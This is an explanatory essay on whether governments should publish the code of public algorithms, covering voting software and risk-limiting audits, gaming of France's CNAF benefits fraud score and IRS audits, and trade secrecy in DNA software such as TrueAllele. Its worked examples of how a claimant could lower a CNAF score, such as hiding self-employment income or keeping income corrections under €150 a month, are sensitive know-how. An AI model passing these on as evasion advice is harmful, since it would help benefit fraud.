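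This still doesn't show whether the official program came from the published code. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program a computer can run, often adds the date or a folder name, so two people who compile the same code get files with different fingerprints. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the code with the same tools gets an identical file and can compare its fingerprint with the official one.

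Federal certification relies on a "trusted build", which the manufacturer and the test laboratory vouch for. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026) required both to sign a letter before VotingWorks could be certified. The letter had to confirm that they had carried out a trusted build, stored the software in an approved repository and given election officials a tool to identify it. Unless the build is also reproducible, the public has to take their word that the program was built from the published code. The laboratory's detailed findings on the source code are proprietary, even though the code itself is public.

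Fingerprints have other limits:

- Someone has to measure the machine. If the machine calculates its own fingerprint, a malicious program can simply display the right number. An official can avoid this by reading the storage with separate equipment, but voters can't, and somebody could change the program afterwards.
- The check covers only the files it includes. It can miss altered chips or the low-level software that starts the machine. Each election also needs a new file telling the scanner which oval belongs to which candidate, and a mistake there can give votes to the wrong person while the main program is exactly as published.
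- A matching fingerprint shows that the program is the approved one, which may itself contain a flaw. Every copy of Swiss Post's program could have matched the published code and still contained the trapdoor.

(The first of these problems also arises when an agency tells the public which language model it runs.)

### Making the result independent of the software

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer, and John Wack, of the American standards institute NIST, proposed a different goal, called software independence. A voting system meets it if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The software may still make mistakes, but other evidence must be able to expose any mistake that changes who won.

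A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because if its program records votes wrongly, no correct record exists. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes if officials keep the ballots safe and check them. Most American voters already use paper. Undark's *A Transparent, Open-Source Vision for U.S. Elections* reported in early 2024 that about 5% of voters used machines that store votes directly. Roughly two-thirds filled in a ballot by hand and fed it to a scanner. Another quarter used a device that marked the ballot for them, which gives weaker evidence because the paper is only reliable if the voter reads it before handing it in.

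Online voting leaves no paper record, so a system like Swiss Post's has to rely on mathematical proofs for its independence. The shuffle flaw was so serious because it disabled those proofs, the only thing that would have exposed a false count.

### How many ballots do officials have to check?

Counting every ballot by hand would settle the result but takes a long time. The statistician Philip Stark devised a faster method, the risk-limiting audit. Officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine's results and continue until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count all the ballots by hand, and the hand count decides the election. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand. With a 5% limit, if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 95% chance of ending in a full hand count.

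Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the machines report 55,000 votes for Ana and 45,000 for Ben. The margin is 10,000 votes, or 10% of the ballots. The machines keep a record of how they read each ballot, so officials can draw a ballot at random and compare it with its record.

If Ana did not really win, the machines overstated her lead by at least 10,000 votes. A single ballot can add at most two votes to that error, when a machine counts a vote for Ben as a vote for Ana. So at least 5,000 ballots, or 5%, must differ from their records. The chance that a random ballot matches its record is then at most 95%, and the chance that 59 all match is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Officials can stop if they draw 59 ballots and every one matches.

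Stark's formula for this kind of audit gives a slightly larger sample. With margin m, risk limit α and no discrepancies, officials need about

n = −2γ × ln(α) / m

ballots, where γ is a number a little above 1, usually about 1.04. For a 5% risk limit, ln(α) is about −3.0, so the audit needs some 62 ballots for a margin of 10% and 620 for a margin of 1%. The number of voters hardly matters. A state with ten million ballots and a 10% margin also needs about 62.

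The few extra ballots allow for honest mistakes. If γ were 1, a single ballot marked for Ben but counted for Ana would force a full hand count. With γ at 1.04 and a 10% margin, officials who find such a ballot can make up for it with about 68 more matching ones. If they find a blank ballot that the machine counted for Ana, which overstates her lead by one vote, they need about 14 more.

Many polling places can't use this method because their scanners drop ballots into a box without recording their order. Recording it could reveal how people voted. Officials there can still draw ballots at random and count how many are for each candidate, as in an opinion poll, but this takes far more ballots, on average roughly −2 × ln(α) / m² for a contest between two candidates.

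| Margin | Ballots compared with machine records, no discrepancies | Ballots drawn as a poll, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 600 |
| 5% | 125 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 620 | 60,000 |

The margin in Georgia's 2020 presidential election was under 0.3%, so an audit that sampled ballots would have needed more than 600,000 of them on average. Georgia instead counted every ballot by hand, with the help of Arlo, an open-source audit program from VotingWorks.

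The choice of ballots must also be beyond the control of anyone who might want to hide an error. Officials can roll dice in public and feed the numbers into a published program that lists the ballots to draw. Because the code is open, any voter can run it at home with the same numbers and check the list. But the audit relies on the paper ballots, so it will not reveal whether someone removed a box of them before the draw or whether officials turned away eligible voters.

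### Does publishing the code help attackers?

The three companies that dominate the American market for voting machines show their code to test laboratories but fear that publishing it would reveal weaknesses, much as the Spanish government argued about BOSCO. When suppliers presented their machines to New Hampshire officials in 2023, a representative of ES&S, one of the three, compared publishing the code to putting the blueprints of a new FBI building online.

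Ben Adida, who founded VotingWorks, replies that secrecy mainly keeps out people who would help. *Election integrity requires free software* (Kooyman, 2026) quotes him saying that attackers are "always going to figure it out". Programmers who expect strangers to read their code also have a reason to make it secure without relying on secrecy. And secret code does not always stay secret. According to Undark, an election official in Colorado allegedly let an outsider into county machines in 2021 to copy sensitive data.

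The California and Swiss cases support Adida in one respect, because experts found serious flaws once they had the code. But only a few experts were involved, and those in California were working for the state. Pamela Smith, who heads the election technology group Verified Voting, told Undark that open code may still contain errors nobody has found, because there is so much code and so little time to review it. Adida doesn't expect anyone to read all of VotingWorks's code, which runs to hundreds of thousands of lines. He expects that someone who wonders how the scanner handles a crooked ballot will be able to read the few hundred lines that deal with it. By early 2024 a few outsiders had suggested improvements, and VotingWorks had adopted some of them.

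A shortage of people to read the code matters less when an AI model can search the whole program for flaws. The main limit is now how quickly those flaws are fixed. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws its AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), the list marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

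Voting machines are especially slow to repair, which is a better argument for keeping their code secret than the FBI's argument about blueprints. VotingWorks has to send any change back to the Election Assistance Commission for review or approval before its customers can install it. The laboratory's work on the current version lasted from December 2024 to June 2026. Even if an urgent fix takes a fraction of that time, an attacker with an AI model could find a flaw in the published code and have weeks to use it before an election.

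But AI also weakens secrecy. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026), hobbyists now use it to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. Someone with a copy of a closed voting program could try the same. Getting that copy is harder than buying a game, so secrecy still delays attackers, but it is unlikely to last as long as the machines do. New Hampshire was still using a 1989 model when it looked for a replacement in 2023. VotingWorks also couldn't keep its whole system secret, because the test report lists dozens of components whose code is already public, including the Chromium browser.

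A supplier that intends to publish its code would therefore do best to publish before testing starts, so that friendly readers and their AI models can find flaws in time for the certified version to include the repairs. Where voters use paper, an attacker who finds a remaining flaw still has to reach the scanners, and a proper audit would probably expose a changed result whether or not the code was public. Online voting code is more dangerous to publish because attackers can reach the system from anywhere, but it also most needs outside readers, because voters have no paper record to check and must rely on the system's proofs.

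## Does publishing a model help people cheat it?

Someone who knows how a welfare score works can exploit it from home by changing what they tell the benefits office, whereas an attacker who finds a flaw in voting software still has to reach a machine. Gaming a score means changing one's behaviour or declarations to get a better result while the facts behind the score stay the same. For example, a claimant who is hiding a job might learn that the office mostly checks people who never write to it. They could then keep the job and make a check less likely by writing every month.

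A government may want to keep a model secret to prevent gaming, even when it wrote the model itself and has no supplier to protect. Whether this is a good reason depends on which inputs people can change and how difficult or expensive it is to change them.

### When is it worth changing an answer?

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues set out the standard model of the problem in *Strategic Classification* (2016). An institution publishes a rule. Each person then decides whether to change their details from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the x′ with the highest

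value of the result at x′ − c(x, x′)

People change a detail when the better result is worth more to them than what they give up to make the change. The institution chooses its rule first and wants one that still sorts people correctly after they react to it.

Suppose a benefits office gives claimants two points if they haven't contacted it for three months and two points if they receive more than €500 a month. It checks everyone with more than three points. Two claimants each have four points and receive €650 a month. One is honest and would pay €60 to avoid the trouble of a check. The other is hiding a job, would have to repay €3,000 if investigators found it, and thinks a check would give them a 50% chance of finding it. Avoiding a check is worth €1,560 to the second claimant, which is the same €60 plus half of the €3,000.

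| | Send an email (costs €1 of time) | Give up €150 a month (costs €1,800 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimant, gains €60 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Claimant hiding a job, gains €1,560 | Worth it | Not worth it |

Both claimants send the email, and both drop out of the checks. After that, the office can't use silence to identify who has a hidden job, because the only people who stay silent are those who haven't read the rule, and many of them are honest. The office would do better to drop silence as an input and rely on the payment, which neither claimant will give up.

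In theory, an institution that expects people to react to its model should generally put more weight on inputs that are hard to fake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, tested this idea in a field experiment in Kenya. Rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour is to change worked better than ordinary ones when people had a reason to manipulate them. An institution can also offset faking by setting a stricter threshold, but *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), by Milli, Miller and colleagues, shows that this hurts people who already deserved a good result, because they now have to spend effort to meet it.

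Legal scholars disagree about how often gaming is a real threat. Bambauer and Zarsky take it seriously in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), describing decisions by algorithm as a series of moves and countermoves in which each side's response can make the result less accurate or less fair. Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game a disclosed system only in fairly narrow conditions. People can't game a factor they can't change, such as age, and someone who improves a score by becoming a better risk has not gamed it. They add that decision makers tend to want more secrecy than is good for society, so an agency should have to show that the threat exists.

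### What people do when they have to guess

People still react to a secret rule, because they can ask friends who were accepted or pay an adviser. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues study what happens when they do. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a true score of at least 60, but knows that anyone can fake up to ten points, so it sets the bar at 70. If the bar is public, people with a true 60 add ten points and get the loan. If it is secret, some of them guess that the bar is 65, add only five points and are wrongly refused. Ghalme and colleagues call the extra mistakes caused by secrecy the "price of opacity" and work out conditions under which a lender does better by publishing. A lender that never allowed for faking, however, may well do better by keeping its bar secret.

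Keeping a model secret also favours people whose contacts can help them guess how it works. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2022), Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues model groups that learn about a hidden rule from their own members, and find that some groups can end up worse off because they learn less.

Strong evidence on the other side comes from Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide who could receive social programmes. Camacho and Conover report in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that a cluster of households suddenly appeared just on the eligible side of the threshold at about the time local officials received the formula. The cluster was larger where elections for mayor were closer, which suggests that politicians were responsible for much of it. Disclosure did lead to cheating on a large scale, but the government had given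 the formula to officials who could alter the answers and had votes to gain, and keeping it from the public would not have stopped them.

### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, pays housing, family and low-income benefits to 13.8 million households. It has used a risk score since 2010 to help choose which households to check. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, began campaigning for the release of the code in 2022. CNAF replied that fraudsters who knew the criteria could put together files that would escape notice.

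At least some inputs in the older versions would have been easy to fake. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* mentions how often a person logged in to the agency's website. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes another in the version used from 2014 to 2020, the number of months since the claimant last emailed the agency. An email within the past two months lowered the score, a gap of three or four months raised it, and a gap of five months lowered it again. The increase could push a claimant's score from 0.52 to over 0.6, roughly the level at which checks became likely. A claimant who knew about this input could have avoided the increase by sending one email.

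CNAF gave the newspaper *Le Monde* the full code for its two retired models in 2023. For the model then in use, it replaced most of the input names with labels such as "variable_1".

On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code and weights of a new model, which it had started using that month. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents this as the first time the agency had put the source code online. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* says that five days later, in a lawsuit about the score, CNAF filed a brief that still defended keeping the disputed version secret and didn't mention the publication. On 28 January La Quadrature requested the code of that version, which dates from 2018.

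The risk of cheating can hardly justify withholding the 2018 model now. The agency no longer uses it to score anyone, and the old code could help people cheat only by hinting at how the new model works, but anyone can already read the new model.

### How the new score works

The model estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that statisticians built it from 12,000 files that staff had chosen at random and checked. About 18% contained such an overpayment. Because the files were chosen at random, the model did not learn from inspectors' earlier suspicions, unlike Rotterdam's model, which partly did.

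It is a logistic regression, the same method as the housing office's review score, and CNAF publishes an odds ratio for each answer. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or 1/19. An odds ratio of 1.3 multiplies the odds by 1.3. (It is the exponential of the coefficient, so multiplying odds ratios is the same as adding coefficients.)

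There are two models because France began filling in claimants' quarterly income declarations with payroll data, nationally from March 2025. The first model has 17 inputs and covers the months before that change, while the second has 11 and covers the months after it. The final score is an average of the two, weighted by how many of the past 24 months fall in each period, and the first model will drop out of the average in March 2027.

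Take a couple in which the claimant works and the spouse does not. A child of 20 with a part-time job lives with them. They receive €260 a month in activity bonus, a top-up for people on low wages. In the first model the spouse's inactivity has an odds ratio of 1.3, a child over 19 has 1.5 and a bonus above €250 has 2.7:

1.3 × 1.5 × 2.7 ≈ 5.3

If an otherwise similar household without these features had a 5% chance of an overpayment, this couple's chance would be about 22% (odds of 5.3/19, or about 0.28).

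A bonus of €260 also takes the couple's total benefits above €200 a month, which multiplies the odds by another 1.5. They also have to declare their income every quarter, which seems to multiply the odds by 1.9. CNAF lists this input as the presence of alimony in the quarterly declarations, but the table assigns a factor of 1.9 both to people who declare alimony and to people who declare that they receive none. Only households to whom the question doesn't apply get a factor of 1. The input therefore appears to identify people who file quarterly declarations, whether or not they are separated. With both factors, the odds are 15 times as high as at the start, and the chance is 44%.

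Nobody could have noticed the oddity about alimony from the list of inputs alone. The code contains details that even the explanatory note leaves out. For instance, La Quadrature found in the code that the input for children's activity counts only children over 16.

### Which answers could the couple fake?

| Input | Odds ratio before and after pre-filling | How to avoid it | Cost to the claimant |
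|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse without work | 1.3 / 1.3 | Report a job for the spouse | Lower benefits if the declared pay counts |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 / 2.1 | Take the child off the file | Any benefits that depend on the child |
| Activity bonus above €250 | 2.7 / 2.6 | Declare more income | Part of the bonus |
| Self-employment (only a recent change counts in the first model) | 1.8 / 1.8 | Don't declare it | Nothing, unless someone finds out |
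| Repeated downward corrections of pre-filled income | Not used / 2.9 | Keep them small | A smaller gain from lying |

The first three are poor targets for cheating. The couple would have to give up money, and an invented job would not match the payroll data. In some cases, claimants can lower their score by telling the truth. According to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the model counts an inactive spouse because claimants often fail to report or update what the spouse does. A claimant who reads this and reports the spouse's new job lowers the score by correcting the error, which is what the agency wants.

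Near a threshold, though, cheating the model can cost little. If the couple declared slightly more income than they earned, so that their bonus fell from €260 to €249, they would lose €132 over a year. The odds ratio for the bonus would fall from 2.7 to 1.9 and their estimated chance from 44% to 36%. They still wouldn't know whether that was enough to avoid a check, because no fixed score triggers one. Inspectors work from a ranked list and also consider other factors, such as how far they have to travel.

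Self-employment is a more serious weakness. Someone who earns money through an online platform and declares it gets a higher score than someone who hides it. People already had a reason to hide this income, since undeclared income means higher benefits, but from the published table they can learn that hiding it also keeps their score down.

The last input in the table may be the most useful to a cheat. Claimants can correct a pre-filled income if it is wrong. The factor of 2.9 applies to those who have done so in at least two declarations, lowering their income by more than €150 a month on average, where a specialist unit has not examined the correction. Anyone who wants to understate their wages now knows to keep the average reduction below €150 a month. The same information may lead an honest worker whose employer reported too much pay to accept the wrong figure, and a lower benefit, to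 avoid attracting attention. CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025) records that corrections are rare and mostly mistaken, which implies that some are right.

Few of the people the score flags are fraudsters who would study it. In 2024, 7% of the checks it prompted found fraud. People who have made a mistake without knowing it have nothing in particular to hide, but they may still want to avoid an inspector who can arrive unannounced, question neighbours and go through bank records.

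When CNAF built the new model, it removed the inputs that people could easily change, namely logins, phone calls and exchanges of documents, apart from the income corrections. It did this as part of an ethics policy rather than to prevent gaming, but the change also made the score safer to publish.

There is no public sign so far that claimants have gamed the new score. CNAF (2026) reported in April that people had accepted 96% of pre-filled declarations without asking for changes, but most of the period this figure covers came before the code was public. A better test would be whether, over the coming years, checks based on the score find fewer overpayments while random checks find more among people with low scores. Even this will be hard to interpret, because pre-filling is also changing which mistakes people make.

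### The discrimination case

Publication had a quicker effect in court. In October 2024, fifteen organisations led by La Quadrature brought a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more have since joined. They want the court to annul CNAF's refusal to stop using the score, according to a brief published by ANAS, a social workers' association that is party to the case. Fifteen days after the new code appeared, they filed another brief that examined each of the code's odds ratios.

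The organisations argue that the model discriminates directly, because it raises people's scores based on facts about their family and poverty. CNAF, according to its opponents, answers that it needs the same facts to work out what people are entitled to. The organisations reply that using the number of children to choose whom to investigate treats some people worse, while using it to calculate a benefit does not. They are right that these are different uses. But CNAF argues that the law allows such a criterion if it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means, so the court also has to consider whether the agency could find overpayments well enough without it.

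The claim of indirect discrimination rests on CNAF's own figures, which are not in the code. Lone parenthood is not an input, and nearly all lone parents fall into the neutral category for activity. But lone parents received 43% of the highest 5% of scores in the first new model and 40% in the second. They account for 27% of large, long-running overpayments. Such overpayments appear in 31% of lone parents' files and 18% of all files, which implies that lone parents make up about 16% of claimants. The figures show that the burden falls disproportionately on lone parents, but not that the model misjudges them, because a difference in underlying rates can produce such a gap, as with COMPAS.

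CNAF plays down the effect by pointing out that the score prompts under 1% of its 31.5 million checks. Most of those checks are automatic comparisons with other agencies' data, but the score prompts 46% of the checks in which an inspector meets the claimant in person.

The parties also disagree about who makes the decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The organisations say the score in effect determines the decision, while CNAF says its inspectors make it. The agency's ethics working group heard evidence for both views: inspectors check almost all files in the top 1%, but under the 2018 model they left 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more unchecked for a year.

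France's ombudsperson has sided with the organisations on discrimination, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), which expected a public hearing in spring 2026. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since.

### Why tax offices have a better case

The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, ranks tax returns with a secret formula that it builds from audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Federal law lets it withhold its standards for selecting returns if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

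Suppose a self-employed designer has $80,000 in receipts and $15,000 in real expenses, and the tax office publishes a rule that it audits anyone whose claimed expenses exceed 30% of receipts. The designer can claim $23,900, just under the limit, and save $2,225 at a tax rate of 25%. Lowering a CNAF score usually means giving up some money, but here the designer saves money by overstating expenses and knows from the rule how much to claim. If the limit were secret, the designer would have to guess and might claim less to be safe.

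This works only because no one else reports the designer's expenses. IRS estimates for 2014 to 2016 put misreporting at about 1% for wages from which employers withhold tax, and 55% for income that almost no one but the taxpayer reports. Secrecy therefore matters most for the second kind of income. The same distinction applies to wages and self-employment income in the French score.

An agency can keep its thresholds secret and still publish its results. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used confidential tax records to estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS does not record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. The disparity arose partly because the IRS concentrated on wrongly claimed tax credits and tried to avoid audits that find nothing. Looking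 for the largest sums of unpaid tax would have led to fewer audits of Black taxpayers. The IRS could publish its audit priorities and the resulting audit rates without revealing its thresholds.

### Ways to publish more and lose less

Random checks are the usual answer to gaming, because no one can avoid them by changing an input. CNAF checks about 6,000 randomly chosen files a year, so a household's chance of selection is about 1 in 2,300. The sample is large enough to measure errors, but the chance of selection is too low to deter cheating. If the agency moved half of its 166,000 score-based checks to random selection, the chance would still be only 0.6% a year. Someone who gained €3,000 a year by cheating, and faced no other risk of being caught, would still come out ahead on average unless being caught cost them at least €500,000. Random checks are mainly useful for showing whether people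 have learned to beat the score.

An agency can deter more gaming by choosing whom to check through a lottery in which a higher score means a higher chance of a check. Suppose the benefits office checks everyone with a score above 0.60, and an email lowers a claimant's score from 0.61 to 0.59. The email removes the check, which is worth €60 to the honest claimant. If the chance of a check is instead half the score, the same email lowers it from 30.5% to 29.5%. That is worth 60 cents, less than the €1 of time the email takes. The claimant hiding a job still gains about €16, so the lottery reduces gaming without ending it. It also addresses a concern raised in CNAF's ethics committee that people with low scores might escape these checks entirely. However, inspectors spend more time on files that are probably correct.

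CNAF used delayed release in 2023, when it handed over its retired models and masked the live one. This protects the live model only if it differs from the old ones. The committee noticed that the 2018 and 2025 models pick out much the same groups, because the structure of the benefits has hardly changed. Delay also means that people learn about a fault after it has affected them. By the time reporters published their analysis of the 2014–2020 model in December 2023, inspectors had visited people's homes for years on the basis of its scores. Delayed release suits an agency that changes its thresholds often, as a tax office could do every year.

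An agency can also name a model's inputs without publishing its numbers. Withholding every number in CNAF's model would have concealed too much, as the alimony input shows. But CNAF could have published every odds ratio and withheld only the €150 limit on income corrections, sharing it with the court and an outside auditor. Claimants would still have known that repeated corrections count against them and could have objected, but someone planning to understate their wages would have had to guess how much they could safely leave out.

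## Can a supplier's trade secret justify keeping the code closed?

CNAF built its own risk score, so it could publish the code when it chose to. An agency that buys a program may need the supplier's agreement first, and suppliers often refuse because they regard the code as a trade secret. The owner of COMPAS refused for this reason when Eric Loomis wanted to check his score.

### What a trade secret protects

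A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to keep secret. Source code can qualify, and so can a recipe or a customer list. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it, but not a rival who works out the same thing independently. The protection ends once the information is public.

Other forms of intellectual property work without secrecy. A patent protects an invention in return for a published description, and copyright forbids copying a program's text even if everyone can read it. Spain had only a copyright in BOSCO, and that copyright did not defeat Civio's request. American software companies have had more reason to rely on secrecy since 2014, when a Supreme Court ruling made software harder to patent. In 2016 Congress also let owners of trade secrets sue for theft in federal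 court.

*From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) argues that companies now use trade secret law to conceal information generally, not only to stop competitors from taking it. Public records law has also made concealment easier. Since 2019, federal agencies have been able to withhold a company's confidential business information without showing that its release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. Kapczynski (2022) describes older, largely forgotten US Supreme Court cases that put the public's right to know before a company's secrets. In 1919, the court let Kansas require a syrup company to print the proportions of its ingredients on the label.

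### The supplier's case

Suppose a company spends $4 million writing a program and expects 20 agencies to buy it. To recover the money, it must earn $200,000 from each, on top of its running costs. If the first agency publishes the code, a rival can rewrite the program, offer it to the other 19 for little more than the running costs, and win every contract. A company that expects this won't write the program, or won't sell it to governments. Copyright may not help, because it protects the text of a program but not the method, and copying is hard to prove in court when the code has been carefully rewritten.

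The public can also lose if a supplier withdraws rather than disclose its code. TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, has helped to clear defendants as well as convict them, and more than 250 defence teams have used it.

The trade-secret argument is strongest for a small company whose only product uses a method that nobody else knows. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, fits this description only in part. It has patented the program and published its mathematics, and it says at least ten other groups have developed similar software. A competitor who read the code would learn how Cybergenetics turned the mathematics into a working program, which has some value but is only part of the invention.

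### What a defence expert found in New York's DNA program

DNA software is a hard test for secrecy because prosecutors use its output as evidence of guilt. A swab from a gun often contains DNA from several people, which laboratory staff can't always tell apart. Programs like TrueAllele calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if an unrelated person had. Roughly, they calculate a ratio for each of several locations in the DNA and multiply the results.

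New York City's crime laboratory developed a program of this kind, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 cases starting in 2011. Although a public body owned the program, the laboratory called the code proprietary and refused to show it to defence lawyers. Some of them built a copy from the published method. They report in a piece from CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre, that their copy often gave the same answers as FST but sometimes did not, and that they couldn't tell which program was wrong.

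The ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that in July 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the FST code to the defence in a gun case. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the published descriptions of FST did not mention. It dropped a DNA location from the calculation, without telling the user, if the frequencies of the variants found there in a sample added up to more than 0.97.

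A sample like that contains nearly every common variant, so the location usually reveals little about who contributed. But the location can still help a suspect. Suppose two locations give ratios of 10 and 8, and a third gives 0.2 because the suspect carries a variant that is missing from the sample. The combined ratio is 16. If the program drops the third location, the ratio is 80, and the evidence looks five times as strong as it should.

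People still disagree about how much this mattered. The laboratory called Adams's criticisms cosmetic and stood by its results. John Buckleton, who created the rival program STRmix, and his colleagues described the function as minor and largely innocuous. The laboratory was already replacing FST with STRmix, so the review may not be why it stopped using FST. But the secrecy had also hidden how the laboratory handled an error in the program. A laboratory official later disclosed that staff had found a mathematical problem in early 2011, taken FST offline, rewritten parts of it, and resumed casework without a full new validation or a report to the state's oversight commission.

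Caproni's order at first forbade Adams and the lawyers to share what they had learned, so their findings could not help anyone else whose case had involved FST. She lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of ProPublica, which put the code online. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the laboratory did not oppose lifting the order. It also agreed to release Adams's full statements because it thought the blacked-out passages had made people misunderstand the code.

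### On what terms may the defence read TrueAllele?

Corey Pickett was accused of a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to a ski mask, and the program TrueAllele also linked him to a revolver. His lawyers asked for its source code so they could challenge the program before the judge decided whether to admit its results.

Cybergenetics offered to let an expert inspect the code under supervision and take notes by hand. The defence would automatically owe $1 million if anyone mishandled the material, even through carelessness, and would have to buy $3 million of insurance. The code runs to about 170,000 lines. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through it. He was arguing that reading the code was pointless, but his estimate also showed that nobody could review the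 program properly with handwritten notes.

The trial judge refused to order anything better. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court overturned that decision. It accepted that the code was a trade secret but held that Pickett could have it, along with bug reports, change logs and test records, under a protective order. This is a court order that lets named people use material for one case and punishes them if they pass it on. A defendant must first show a particular need for the code, and the trial judge should consider:

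- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
- how specific the request is;
- how the court can protect the company's property;
- anything else particular to the case.

The court left the details of the order to the trial judge but criticised the company's terms. It pointed to a model order that federal judges in northern California use in patent disputes, which has no automatic fine and lets experts print parts of the code. The two sides in those disputes are often competitors, so a leak could be very expensive, and a rival software company is a much greater commercial threat than a murder defendant.

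A few weeks later, a federal judge in Pittsburgh also ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, in the case of Lafon Ellis. At first, the defence teams in both cases could only view the code on a read-only tablet and take notes on paper. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that they later won an electronic copy they could run and test. By the company's count, 20 earlier requests for the code had failed.

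### Should criminal courts protect trade secrets at all?

At least 21 American states have a trade secret privilege in their rules of evidence, which lets the owner refuse to hand over the information. A protective order makes the owner hand it over but limits what the recipient may do with it. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that criminal courts should use protective orders instead of recognising a trade secret privilege.

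Part of her argument, summarised in Pamela Samuelson's Jotwell review, is historical. Early courts recognised no trade secret privilege, and the model rules that introduced one in the twentieth century applied it only to civil cases. California extended it to criminal cases in 1991 to keep secrets from the public, not from the accused. In 2015, in another case about TrueAllele, an appeal court used it for the first time to keep evidence from a defendant's lawyers.

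Her main practical point is that criminal cases carry very little of the risk that a privilege guards against. In a civil case, the person asking for the secret may be a competitor, but criminal defendants and their lawyers are unlikely to compete with a DNA software company. Prosecutors already accept protective orders when they have a secret to guard. The U.S. Department of Justice advises them on how to obtain these orders in trade secret theft cases, because the trial could expose what was stolen.

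A supplier can answer that a protective order punishes a leak but doesn't undo it. Perlin stresses that anyone can copy a text file, and a fine on a defence expert would not repay a company that had lost its market. The strength of this objection depends on how the company already handles the code. Wexler's later article, *Law Enforcement Privilege*, proposes a test for secret police methods that would also suit trade secrets. Under that test, the judge should ask who has had access so far and on what conditions, and should normally order disclosure if a protective order would be at least as strict.

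STRmix also seems to weaken the investment argument. Its owner has never claimed a trade secret to keep the code from a defendant, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, and New York still chose STRmix to replace FST. Showing the code to defence experts has evidently not ruined the business. Publishing it might do more harm, because those experts work under confidentiality orders.

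### Is it enough to test the program?

Perlin also replies that nobody needs the code. People judge a car by driving it, he says, not by reading its blueprints: "Lawyers read, scientists test." The New Jersey ruling offers some support for this. The judges cited a coding error in STRmix that affected 60 Australian cases as proof of what code review can find, but they also acknowledged that testing had found the errors in STRmix first. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) complained that several of the briefs in the case had misdescribed its software.

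But a DNA program is harder to test than a car. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and count how often the program links someone to a mixture that doesn't contain their DNA. It can't check the size of the likelihood ratio this way, because the ratio has no true value to measure. A laboratory can compare a breathalyser reading with a blood sample, but if TrueAllele gives a ratio of 11 trillion, no measurement can show that it should have been 11 billion.

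The company's own involvement also weakens the validation studies. Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that the New Jersey court examined. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, also pointed out that all the studies the prosecution cited predated the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's evidence. An update can introduce an error that an earlier test could not have caught.

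A federal appeal court nevertheless sided with the company in March 2026. Police in Pennsylvania had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identity card, and TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion for his DNA. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) held for the court that the government didn't have to disclose the source code to show that the program was reliable enough for a trial. The defence already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles to test. Cybergenetics had also run the evidence through five unrelated programs, and all gave similar ratios.

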